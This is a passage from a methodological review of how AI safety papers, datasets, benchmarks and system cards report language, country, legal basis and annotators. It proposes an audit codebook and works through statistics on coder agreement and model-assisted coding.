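Even a paper that names a language may tell readers little about it. English came up nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language, and most other languages appeared mainly in studies of many languages at once. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A reporting audit would correctly mark Afrikaans as named, but readers would learn little about safety in Afrikaans.

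Some authors may already have disclosed the languages they studied, because the online submission system has a field for them, but the answers are private. Yong and colleagues want ACL to publish these answers. Auditors could then compare them with what the papers state.

### The languages of open datasets

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. They examined the languages of the data rather than the wording of papers. Of the datasets, 113 (78%) were only in English, 10 were only in Chinese, and Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language.

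One dataset makes language coverage look much broader than it is, because its makers used automatic translation to produce test items in 106 languages. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

Röttger and colleagues published a list of 44 datasets they knew of, asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and received 51 more. They then found another 49 by following references in the datasets' papers. They didn't rely on keywords because many tests of bias or toxicity never mention safety. This method suits a scattered field, but it was more likely to miss datasets by researchers who don't use those websites or aren't cited by English-language authors. The real share of datasets in other languages may therefore be somewhat higher.

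The 144 datasets are also not all independent. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets. If an early dataset contains a question that assumes American law, later teams can copy it into their own, and a count of datasets would then count one team's choice several times.

Röttger and colleagues also tallied the institutions that published the datasets. Of the 20 most prolific, 16 are based in the United States. The exceptions are Bocconi University in Italy, Oxford, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University. (Bocconi's 11 datasets may partly reflect how the search began, since three of the review's four authors work there.)

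An institution's address is sometimes a useful clue to who wrote the test items. People wrote about half of the datasets by hand, usually the authors themselves. The clue is much weaker when a team hired crowd workers or had a language model generate the items, as the makers of 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024 did. Even when the authors wrote the items, the address doesn't establish what law or customs they had in mind.

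### Stated blind spots and local harms

Yu and colleagues found that 72 of 210 benchmarks (34%) describe their blind spots. They counted a wide range of statements, including warnings about data contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test items during training, and about the difference between a test and harm in the real world. A team could have met the criterion without mentioning a country or a law, so the share that state national limits is probably well below 34%.

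Mustafa and Wu assessed local suitability more directly by scoring their 27 safety benchmarks from 0 to 2 on nine features. The average was 0.81 for locally derived harm categories and 0.44 for dialect and the mixing of languages. The highest average, 1.44, was for reporting results separately for each language.

These averages are hard to interpret because the scores are ranks, not amounts. The most common score was 0, which 12 benchmarks got, so the average of 0.81 does not mean that a typical benchmark makes some small local adjustment.

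A score of 0 can also result from unclear reporting, because Mustafa and Wu chose the lower score when a paper described its methods ambiguously. A team that consulted local people about its harm categories but described this vaguely could therefore get the same score as a team that consulted nobody.

The coding was less reliable than that of Yong and colleagues. Mustafa scored all the benchmarks, and Wu then scored 12 of the 37 in the wider review without seeing Mustafa's scores. They gave the same score in 51% of cases, and kappa was 0.43, which is moderate. They were within one point of each other in 92% of cases, but on a three-point scale, two people choosing at random would be within one point 78% of the time.

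Mustafa and Wu reread the papers to settle their 48 disagreements and changed 18 of the original scores. They then tightened the definitions of the four features with the lowest agreement and applied the new definitions to every benchmark. The published scores are probably more consistent than the original ones, but the kappa measures agreement on the original ones. Wu also worked from summaries of the evidence instead of the full papers, so the check could not catch passages the summaries left out.

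All but two of the benchmarks Mustafa and Wu selected cover a language other than English, and their makers had more reason than most to think about local harms. If nearly half of these benchmarks apply a Western taxonomy everywhere, the share among all safety benchmarks is probably higher.

### Safety tests in model reports

Röttger and colleagues also checked what developers report about their own models. They looked at the top 50 entries in July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The entries came from 29 model releases, and developers reported at least one numerical safety result for 16 of those releases.

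Even where results existed, readers often couldn't inspect the tests behind them. In 11 of the 16 cases the developer had used undisclosed data, which nobody outside the company can audit for content, and in three of those it had used nothing else. Among open datasets, developers used TruthfulQA most, in eight releases, followed by BBQ, in six. BBQ is an American bias test, but its title doesn't mention a country, so readers of those six reports would have had to look it up to learn whose stereotypes it covers.

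Yong and colleagues reviewed highly ranked models on the same leaderboard. Developers had published system reports for 24 of them, and 20 of those models supported many languages. Developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language for only five models.

A newer audit has a similar result. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 releases from 2024 to 2026 and found multilingual safety evaluations for four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Command A and Tiny Aya. The figure therefore depends on the practices of two companies.

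Uppadhyay and colleagues put the remaining 19 in one group, in which developers either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests. An audit of national assumptions would need to separate these two cases, because only developers that report English-only testing have told readers about a limit.

They also scored each release from 0 to 5 for how openly the developer reported multilingual testing in general. Listing the languages, for example, earned one point. The 15 models with downloadable weights averaged 2.47, and the eight closed models averaged 0.75. But two of the four models with multilingual safety tests are closed models from Anthropic, so general openness about multilingual testing poorly predicts whether a developer tests safety in several languages.

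Reports on speech models give even less detail. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the model cards, reports and papers for 38 models that accept speech and follow open-ended instructions, and found a documented safety evaluation for 11. Eight of these evaluations were only in English. The other three covered SeaLLMs-Audio, the English and Korean model Raon Speech, and Phi-4-Multimodal, which Microsoft tested in eight languages with data it has not released.

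A footnote in the same paper shows how much such counts depend on the treatment of missing information. Developers of three more models discussed safety but didn't specify the languages of their tests, and Savoldi and colleagues left these models out of the 11. Including them would make the count 14 of 38. A reporting audit should report such cases, because they have the omission it is meant to find.

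### What three system cards state

Of three recent cards from large developers, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the most specific about language. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 policy areas and lists the seven languages it used: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to a conversation), 94.67% of replies to harmful requests were harmless. The model refused none of the benign requests.

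Each of these figures combines all seven languages, so readers can't tell whether the model did worse in Hindi than in English. Yong and colleagues used results from older models to show how widely scores can vary around an average. Vicuna, an early open model, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 across ten languages, but its scores ranged from 94.0 in English to 18.4 in Bengali. The gaps in a current model may be much smaller, but readers can't confirm that from a combined figure.

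Anthropic's list of languages also doesn't identify a country. A 25-year-old who asks in French how to buy cannabis could buy it legally in Montreal, but would be committing a crime in Paris. Anthropic writes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The section on these tests refers to Anthropic's usage policy but doesn't specify which country's law determines whether a substance is illegal.

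Anthropic says little about the people involved. It says it finds workers for safety evaluation, adversarial testing and choosing between replies through "data work platforms". It mentions the workers' location only to say that the platforms must maintain safe workplace practices wherever the workers are. For the tests with longer conversations, Anthropic's own policy experts wrote the scenarios and an earlier Claude model played the user. The experts' ideas of harm may therefore matter more in those tests than the crowd workers'.

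OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test prompts mainly by their source. For its main safety tests, OpenAI used conversations meant to represent difficult cases from real use of its products. It counts a reply as safe if the reply doesn't violate OpenAI's own safety policies. In the sections on these tests, on images and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI names no language or country and doesn't describe any human raters. Readers can't tell how many of the conversations are in English, though they might well be in dozens of languages.

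OpenAI also tested how the model treats users under 18, including when they ask about age-restricted goods and services. It doesn't say in that section whose age limits apply. A 17-year-old can legally buy beer in Germany but not in the United States, so readers can't tell from the section how the test treats a German 17-year-old who asks about buying beer. OpenAI may have chosen one rule for all countries, which would be a defensible policy.

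Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, covers multilingual safety in one row of a table. The row describes an automated evaluation of safety policies "across multiple languages" but doesn't name the languages. It reports a change of +0.1% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the note "non-egregious". Since it gives only the change, readers can't work out how often either model broke the policies.

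The Google and Anthropic cards both report a multilingual safety test, but only Anthropic's names the languages. In the passages described here, neither card links its results to the laws of a particular country. An auditor using a codebook with a single box for "multilingual safety evaluation" would code the two cards the same, but one using a codebook with a separate box for named languages would code them differently.

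### Why the percentages can't be pooled

The table shows why the counts can't be combined into one reliable estimate of how often safety researchers state their assumptions.

| Review | Sample | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Just over 200 safety papers from ACL venues, 2020–2024 | 50.6% of the English-only papers don't name English | Wording of papers |
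| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open text datasets, 2018–2024 | 113 (78%) are only in English | Contents of datasets |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | 72 (34%) specify risks they leave out | Stated limitations of any kind |
| Mustafa and Wu | 27 safety benchmarks, nearly all with a language other than English, 2019–2026 | 12 (44%) apply a Western taxonomy everywhere | Design, as far as the papers describe it |
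| Uppadhyay and colleagues | 23 model releases, 2024–2026 | 4 (17%) report multilingual safety tests | Tests that developers chose to report |
| Savoldi and colleagues | 38 speech models | 3 (8%) report multilingual safety tests | Tests that developers chose to report |

Multiplying the 78% and 50.6% in the first two rows gives about 40%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of safety datasets that are in English and come with a paper that doesn't mention it, because many of the ACL papers don't introduce a dataset. They may present a new attack on a model, for instance, or a way to train it. Dataset makers could be more careful than other authors about naming the language, because they expect others to reuse their data, or they could be less careful, and neither count can settle which is true.

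The reviewers also disagree about what counts as safety research. Yong and colleagues included factual errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) as one of their topics, while Röttger and colleagues excluded tests of factual accuracy unless they bore directly on safety. A test of whether models invent the dates of battles could therefore count as safety research only in Yong and colleagues' review. A dataset on gender stereotypes whose paper never uses the word "safe" could count only in Röttger and colleagues' review.

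The choice of sample can even determine the answer in advance. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 of the about 1,500 studies its search returned. It excluded purely English work, so the share of English-only papers in its sample is zero. Including this review in an average would make English look less dominant, only because the review had a different purpose.

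Pooling the reviews would also count some benchmarks more than once. Röttger and colleagues reviewed HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and so did Yu and colleagues. Well-known English benchmarks are the most likely to appear in several reviews, so the combined figure would give them extra weight.

The last two rows both concern multilingual safety tests in developers' reports, but they count models differently. Combining them would give 7 out of 61, or 11%, which would not describe a clear group of models. Savoldi and colleagues took only the most recent version of each model family, whereas Uppadhyay and colleagues counted Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately. If Uppadhyay and colleagues had counted one release per company, Anthropic and Cohere would each have contributed one success instead of two, and the total number of releases would also have changed.

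English dominates in both the papers and the open datasets, and developers rarely report safety tests in other languages. These results come from separate counts that used different samples and definitions, so a quirk of one search can't explain them all. The current size of the imbalance is less certain, because the review of datasets ends in 2024 and researchers have published many benchmarks for other languages since then.

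### Annotators, law and social groups

There seems to be no published count of how many safety benchmarks state the country where their annotators live. The nearest figure comes from the other half of the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, which covers 51 multilingual benchmarks of all kinds. For eight of them (16%), the makers reported the annotators' demographics, such as geographic origin, ethnicity or education, and for 17 they disclosed what they paid.

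At most 16% of the 51 benchmarks reported their annotators' nationality, because a team that reported only its annotators' education would also count as having reported demographics. Few of the benchmarks deal with safety, and makers of multilingual benchmarks have unusually good reasons to describe their annotators, since readers will want to know who checked each language. Still, the figure is close to that of the earlier audit of knowledge and reading tests, in which four of 30 papers gave a country or region.

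Uppadhyay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the facts from each paper, then checked them against the originals by hand. However, they describe 48 of 219 languages as 37%, when it is 22%. This error doesn't affect the count of annotators, but it is a reason to check the underlying data before relying on the audit's finer details.

Mustafa and Wu recorded a profile of the annotators for each benchmark, but their results give only a single score that combines this profile with community involvement. On that score, eight of the 27 safety benchmarks had no community involvement, 17 had some review by native speakers and two involved local people throughout. A native speaker of Portuguese could live in Lisbon, São Paulo or Maputo, so even a good score does not identify the country.

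A list of countries may not be enough either. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, a benchmark with prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers in eight countries. About two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. If the paper had given only the number of countries, it would have passed a yes-or-no check for location, but readers would not have known that most contributors came from one country.

Legal systems have received even less attention, and no review described here reports how many benchmarks identify the law their labels are based on. The score for local harm categories comes closest, but it compares Western taxonomies with local ones, so it can't distinguish California's law from Portugal's. Yong and colleagues also found almost no multilingual papers on privacy or policy, where national law matters a great deal.

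Researchers have counted which broad social categories datasets cover. Röttger and colleagues identified 33 datasets that test for bias. Of the 14 from 2018 to 2021, 13 covered gender, alone or with other categories such as race or religion. These figures don't show which ethnic or religious groups the items mention, or whether the authors say where the stereotypes come from.

One reason for this imbalance is practical. When a paper doesn't name its language, a coder can open the dataset and recognise English within seconds, as Yong and colleagues in effect did. A dataset rarely contains a comparable clue to where its annotators live or which country's law the label "unsafe" is based on.

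## How would a researcher code safety benchmarks for these assumptions?

Auditors need a list of safety benchmarks before they can count how many state their annotators' country or the law behind their labels. They could list every published benchmark if they want to know what researchers usually write down, or the benchmarks that developers run if they want to know how much readers can learn about the tests behind companies' safety claims.

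*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which checks benchmarks for faulty tasks, drew its sample from two sources. The first was the main results tables of five developers' release reports, and the second was the papers accepted to the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Auditors of national assumptions could use both sources too but should report the two sets separately. The set that developers use is small enough to code in full. Each benchmark in it also matters more, because an unstated American default in BBQ, which several developers use, affects more safety claims than one in an unused test.

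The published set is harder to define. Yu and colleagues searched six conferences and libraries and a preprint server for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They kept only papers written in English. That is reasonable for most reviews, but here it would exclude papers by Korean or Chinese teams writing for readers at home, and those teams may have their own default assumptions. Auditors who can't read such papers should limit their conclusions to papers in English.

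Yu and colleagues found no new patterns in batches of 10 to 15 benchmarks after the first 160, and they continued to 210 to make sure before stopping. A team that does this can be fairly confident that it has seen every common kind of flaw, but it won't know how common each one is. To estimate a percentage, auditors need a random sample. If 35 papers in a random sample of 100 state the annotators' country, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 45%. With 70 out of 200, it narrows to between 29% and 42%.

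### One language at a time

The care taken in building a multilingual benchmark can vary by language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, therefore coded each language slice (the part of a dataset in one language) separately. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French as languages with little, moderate and plentiful data, and found 21 resources with 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. They count 20 datasets because one resource only retested existing prompts.

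The team filled in 31 fields for every slice, including how the items were made, who annotated them, whether a native speaker reviewed them, how well the annotators agreed, and which dialects and scripts the slice covers. The team copied each dataset's harm categories word for word before sorting them into six common ones, so readers who disagree with the sorting can redo it.

The researchers always checked claims first against the paper's methods section and tables, then the repository or dataset card, then the released files. When these sources conflicted, they relied on the paper for how a team had made the data and on the files for what was available.

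The checks led to corrections that reading abstracts would not have. The team had listed one dataset under Hausa because of a plausible description elsewhere, but the repository's list of languages didn't include Hausa. Two datasets that others had described as the work of native speakers were machine translations of English items, and only one of the papers reported that native speakers had corrected the translations. The paper for TukaBench, a set of prompts for African languages, reports 986 Hausa items, but the released files contain 300. NaijaOffens advertises 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. UbuntuGuard is known for expert authorship, but experts wrote only the English questions, from which models generated the rest.

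UbuntuGuard also shows why one description can't cover every language. It put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps, and one native speaker of each language checked 20 pairs of texts. On its own measure of translation quality, the Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4. UbuntuGuard released the Hausa documents even though they fell below its threshold of 70. Hausa dialogues scored 93.3, so the problem was with the policy documents, not Hausa translation in general.

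Coverage of harms was uneven too. Material originally written in French covered four of the six harm categories, Swahili material covered four, and Hausa material covered two. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any such material on self-harm or sexual content. French had none on misinformation, whereas Swahili had some because researchers had collected tweets about a Kenyan election. Many of the Swahili items are less independent than they look, since four of the datasets draw on a shared pool of tweets, and one of these merges three older collections into 101,014 items.

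Only six of the 25 slices had a figure for agreement between annotators in the slice's language. The lowest was a kappa of 0.13, for passages from Kenya that local fact-checkers had graded by severity. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the grades, designed for comparing countries, didn't match the distinctions people in Kenya make.

Their own audit has a similar gap. One person judged each slice. The team discussed doubtful cases and wrote down a reason for every judgement, but it never measured how often two members would agree. It found the datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, so it probably missed some. The team also reports dropping NaijaOffens, but the dataset is still in the paper's table and in the count of 25.

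None of the 31 fields records which country's law the labels follow. The French part of a benchmark might suit Paris, Montreal or Dakar, so an audit of national assumptions needs a separate row for each combination of benchmark version, language and intended place. The Tamil prompts in Pluralis, for example, would fill two rows, one for India and one for Singapore.

### Ten questions and four codes

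The codebook below covers the places where a country's assumptions can enter. The examples are invented.

| Item | Question for the coder | Example of "stated" | Example of "inferable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Which language are the items in? | "All prompts are in English" | The paper prints English items but never names the language |
| Dialect and register | Which variety, and how formal? | "Colloquial Kenyan Swahili" | The items use "colour" and "flat" throughout |
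| Source of the items | Who wrote, translated or copied them? | "Two authors wrote them in Thai" | The files credit an older dataset |
| Intended place | Where should the score hold? | "For chatbots used in Kenya" | Nearly every item has a Kenyan setting |
| Legal basis | Whose rules decide what is illegal? | "We followed Ghana's criminal code" | The labelling guide cites a Ghanaian agency |
| Origin of the taxonomy | Where do the harm categories come from? | "Adapted from a company's usage policy" | The wording matches an earlier benchmark |
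| Annotators' country | Where do the people who labelled the data live? | "Twelve annotators in Nairobi" | "Students at the University of Nairobi" |
| Demographic categories | Which groups do the authors use for annotators and in items, and whose scheme is it? | "Ethnic groups from the Kenyan census" | An unsourced list that matches a census |
| Judge model | Which model scored the replies, and with what instructions? | Its name, version and prompt | The published code calls a named model |
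| Stated limits | Where might the results not hold? | "The labels may not suit other countries" | None, since authors have to state a limit |

A coder marks each item as stated, inferable, not stated or not applicable. "Stated" means that the information is explicit in the paper or its official documentation. "Inferable" means that the coder can point to specific evidence and copies it into the record. The authors' university doesn't count as evidence of where the annotators live, though the language model treated it that way when it coded medical trials. "Not applicable" means that the item doesn't apply to the benchmark, as with questions about a judge model when the benchmark is a multiple-choice test. The team should list these cases in advance, or coders will use this label to excuse omissions.

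Suppose a benchmark asks whether someone may let off fireworks in the garden at 11.30 on an ordinary Tuesday night. The paper says that the items are in British English and that the annotators were students at the University of Leeds. Its labelling guide calls fireworks after 11 p.m. illegal without naming a country. A coder would mark the language as stated and the annotators' country as inferable. A coder in Leeds would probably recognise the British curfew and mark the legal basis as inferable too, while a coder in Manila might mark it as not stated. Having coders from different countries would help, because each is likely to miss their own country's assumptions and notice those of other countries.

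*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) offers a related scheme that two annotators have applied to 16 datasets. Most of these test knowledge or pair images with text, but they include TruthfulQA. The annotators gave 0 if the documentation didn't mention a feature, 1 if it did, and 2 if readers could inspect it, for example in a data field. Nine of the 16 datasets (56%) came with some information about their own annotators, which could be as little as expertise or pay, and none scored 2. For four (25%), the documentation covered conventions such as spelling, date formats or the variety of English. For all 16, it mentioned intended users or uses, but none scored 2 on this feature.

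The 0-to-2 scale measures how well a fact is documented. The four codes also separate facts that a reader could work out from facts that only the team could know. Asking the authors is the only way to learn the second kind, and the Danish researchers' answers about missing outcomes are a reason to treat such replies with caution.

Nayeem and Rafiei also searched the items of 11 text benchmarks for national conventions, such as "color" or "colour" and miles or kilometres. In TruthfulQA, 94% of the conventions they found were American, but fewer than 8% of the items contained any. A content audit should report both figures, because the first alone wrongly suggests that most items contain American conventions.

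The number of items to read depends on the claim. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) coded all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, to establish that every question shared a certain feature, because a sample can't rule out an exception. A researcher who wants to estimate the share of items that depend on American law can read a few hundred chosen at random.

### A trial run on ten papers

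In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes standards of evidence for safety research. Navaie has also publicly registered a plan to measure current practice in a random sample of at least 30 papers from four areas: training on human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, the study of models' inner workings, and robustness. Two people would code each paper on five yes-or-no questions and report how closely they agree.

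So far Navaie has coded ten papers alone.

| Question | Papers with "yes" | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper report worst-case or adversarial results? | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Does it meet the standard for transparency? | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Does it cite independent verification of its main claim? | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Does it discuss remaining risks or limitations? | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
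| Does it meet the standard for complete reporting? | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Navaie argues that the upper limit of 28% is low enough to show that independent verification can't be common in the field. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for coding mistakes, and with only one coder, nobody knows how many mistakes there were. If the full study found no cases in 30 papers, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

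All four papers with worst-case results came from red-teaming and robustness, where worst-case tests are the subject of the research. The overall 40% therefore depends on how many papers from each area are in the sample. Benchmark audits would have the same problem if they mixed bias tests, whose makers have to choose social groups, with tests on chemical weapons.

Nine papers discussed limitations, but any substantive discussion of limits counts under Navaie's question. The last codebook item is narrower and covers only where the results might not hold.

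The kappa of 0.79 in the paper's abstract comes from a separate audit of eight well-known papers, which used a different set of questions. A second person coded three of the papers. The coding rules from that audit are still useful. Coders may use only the paper, its appendices and material it links to, and a promise that data are "available on request" doesn't count unless the authors explain how to get them. When in doubt, coders choose the lower score. This makes the coding more consistent but also lowers the counts, so auditors who adopt the rule should mark the doubtful cases and show how much they affect the counts.

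### When two coders disagree

Practice before the main coding reduces disagreement. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, all 32 annotators first passed a 100-item test that required a score of 95%. Two annotators then coded each of 824 texts, and a third person settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on the main question in 90% of cases (kappa = 0.87).

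Yu and colleagues practised coding on ten benchmarks and discussed every difference. They then had one author code each benchmark and another check the result. Checking is quicker than coding from scratch and catches some mistakes. But the second person has already seen the first person's answer, so the check can't measure how often two people coding independently would agree.

Suppose two coders separately read 100 papers and record whether each paper states the annotators' country. For this calculation, the other three codes count as "no".

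| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 papers, or 0.85. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The first coder says yes to 25% of the papers and the second to 30%, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of the papers and no to 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

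κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Many researchers would call this substantial agreement, but the main result still depends on how the third person settles the 15 disputed papers. The share of papers that state the country would be 20% if that person always chose "no" and 35% if they always chose "yes". Auditors should therefore publish the table of disagreements as well as kappa, and calculate kappa before anyone settles the disagreements, as Mustafa and Wu did.

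Nearly the same kappa can come from much lower raw agreement. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software-engineering research, two people sorted 88 papers into 22 kinds of problem. They agreed on only 66% of the papers, but kappa was 0.624 because, with so many labels, chance agreement was about 9%.

Rare answers cause the opposite problem, and few papers are likely to state a legal basis. If two coders read 100 papers, they might both find a legal basis in one paper, each find one in a different paper that the other coder misses, and agree that the remaining 97 have none. They would agree on 98% of the papers, but kappa would be only about 0.49, because two people who nearly always say "no" will usually agree by chance. One more shared "yes" would raise kappa a lot.

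Measuring agreement between coders also requires care with missing information. For some graded questions, *Protection Is Not One Event* excludes pairs in which a coder answered "not reported", because that answer has no place on a scale from low to high. In a reporting audit, "not stated" is the result of interest, and excluding it would remove the hardest decisions from the measure.

### A model as one of the coders

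A language model can do most of the coding in a large audit. For *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, the researchers fixed the codebook before the model started coding. For each paper, the model returned a label, the supporting words from the title or abstract, a reason and a confidence level. People also coded 88 of the papers. When labelling the kind of problem, the model's kappa with them ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, and it agreed with each person at least as well as they agreed with each other. A safety audit would need more than titles and abstracts, since a paper may mention its annotators only in an appendix.

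A model that makes known errors can still give a usable count. Its sensitivity is the share of papers stating a fact that it marks correctly, and its specificity is the share of the other papers that it correctly marks as not stating it. If a model reports that 30% of papers state the annotators' country, the corrected share is:

(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

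If the model labels 30% of papers as stating the country, the estimated true share is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.72, or about 35%. This uses a sensitivity of 0.77, as in the medical audit by Srinivasan and colleagues, and an assumed specificity of 0.95. In a set of 1,000 papers, 347 would state the country. The model would correctly label 267 of them and wrongly add 33 of the other 653, for a total of 300.

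The correction depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the false alarms would roughly cancel the misses, and the corrected share would equal the observed 30%. The problem is worse for rare items. If the model flags 5% of papers as stating a legal basis and its specificity is 0.95, the corrected share is zero, because false alarms alone could account for every case. Auditors would then have to read all the flagged papers.

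People need to hand-code a random sample of papers to estimate both rates separately for each item, because a model that easily recognises the name of a language may be poor at recognising a legal basis. The correction fixes only the total and doesn't identify which papers the model got wrong.

Disagreement between models can help find those papers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that the models had labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models had labelled differently. Auditors could have two people code the papers on which models disagree, and a third settle disputes. They should still check a random sample of the rest, since models trained on similar text may miss the same national assumptions and give the same wrong label.

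### Turning codes into percentages

Each item needs its own percentage, because adding the ten into a score would repeat the mistake that Puljak conceded about medical checklists.

Auditors should exclude papers coded "not applicable" from the calculation. If 15 of 100 benchmarks involved no human annotators and 17 of the other 85 state the annotators' country, the rate is 17 out of 85, or 20%. Auditors should report the shares for "stated" and "inferable" separately, because a reader who must search the files for clues is worse off than one who finds the answer in the paper. They should also group benchmarks that share items, like the four Swahili datasets, and show whether the results change when each group counts once.

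### A codebook made in one country

The questions may suit one country better than others. *Race, Ethnicity, and Other Cultural Background Factors in Trials* (De Jesús-Romero, Holder-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 trials of internet-based therapy for depression, in which patients work through exercises on a website or app. Fifteen of the 17 American trials reported participants' race, but only two trials from elsewhere did, one in Britain and one in Australia. None of the 12 German or ten Swedish trials reported it.

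An auditor who asked only about race would conclude that American researchers describe their participants well and that German researchers barely describe theirs. Part of the difference may reflect different institutional expectations. American health funders have had guidelines on including minorities since the 1990s, while ethics boards in some other countries may restrict questions about race.

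De Jesús-Romero and colleagues foresaw the problem and also looked for language, nationality, migration status, and country of birth or residence. Of 46 papers on trials outside the United States, 25 (54%) reported at least one of these. That only partly closes the gap, and most of the information was indirect. Of the 13 papers that reported a language, 11 mentioned it only as a requirement for taking part, such as fluent Dutch. Under the four codes, those mentions would count as "inferable".

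Coders write down which demographic categories a paper uses instead of choosing from a list of acceptable ones. A coder would copy "migration background" from a German paper and mark it as stated. If the authors explain that they chose not to collect such data, as two of the Pluralis teams did, the coder should record the reason next to "not stated".

Other items may have the same weakness. "Legal basis" suggests a written statute, but a benchmark's makers might base some labels on religious rulings or customary law. The question therefore asks about rules, and coders should accept any source the makers name. A trial run on papers from several countries, with coders who know those countries, would probably find more such problems than a discussion within one department.

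### Country as a stand-in for culture

Several items in the codebook concern countries, and anthropologists have long objected to treating a country as having one culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to 20 benchmarks that test language models' knowledge or treatment of cultures, and mark six as using the nation as a proxy for culture. For example, SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as representing "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers elsewhere.

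The six can't be turned into a rate, because AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand to illustrate recurring problems. (Their table has 21 rows, although they say they reviewed 20 benchmarks.) The criticism doesn't depend on the number, though. Reporting that annotators are Nigerian identifies their country, but a Muslim trader in Kano and a Pentecostal student in Lagos may judge the same reply very differently.

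They suggest treating the nation as one layer among several, alongside local, religious and diaspora communities, and they accept that it remains useful for matters such as regulation. For an audit, this means recording the country when it determines the answer. Law is the clearest case, but some laws are regional. Gujarat largely bans alcohol, while the neighbouring Indian state of Maharashtra allows its sale, so "Indian law" would be too vague a legal basis for a question about buying beer.

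Coders should copy the paper's most specific description of its annotators, such as a city, a first language or a religion, and note how many annotators fit it. They should also record whether the published data include each annotator's labels or only the majority label. AlKhamissi and colleagues found six benchmarks that assume people within a culture agree on its norms. With individual labels, other researchers could test that assumption, for example by comparing annotators in Kano with those in Lagos.

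Coders can also record how far a paper's claims extend beyond its annotators. Suppose two teams each hire 12 students in Cairo. One team writes that students in Cairo labelled the replies, and the other writes that the labels reflect Egyptian values. Both state the annotators' country, but the second team has made a claim about more than 100 million people, including groups it did not sample, such as farmers in Upper Egypt.

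## What can be concluded when a paper says nothing?

Coders who use this codebook will often have to mark the annotators' country as "not stated". The team may have considered where its annotators lived but left this out of the paper, so the code alone doesn't establish that the team never thought about it.

Reviewers of medical trials have the same problem. According to Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance* (2019) on judging the risk of bias, a missing description doesn't necessarily mean that the methods were poor. Authors also leave out details for lack of space, by oversight or on an editor's advice.

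*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) treats missing information about annotators as a lack of transparency, not as evidence that the annotators were untrained. The team used a language model to record what 1,603 papers on language technology reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. For 90% of the tasks, the papers' authors explained how they had recruited the annotators, but they gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24% and their training for only 19%.

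### Unreported safeguards in medical trials

Several medical teams have measured how often researchers had used a safeguard that their paper didn't mention. Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004), in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, compared 58 papers with the protocols of the 56 cancer trials they described. One publicly funded American research network had run all the trials. It had concealed the allocation every time, but only 24 papers mentioned this, so the other 34 left out a safeguard that had been used. In 44 cases, the network had calculated in advance how many patients it needed, but only nine papers reported the calculation. About 70% of the papers that omitted it therefore came from trials that had one.

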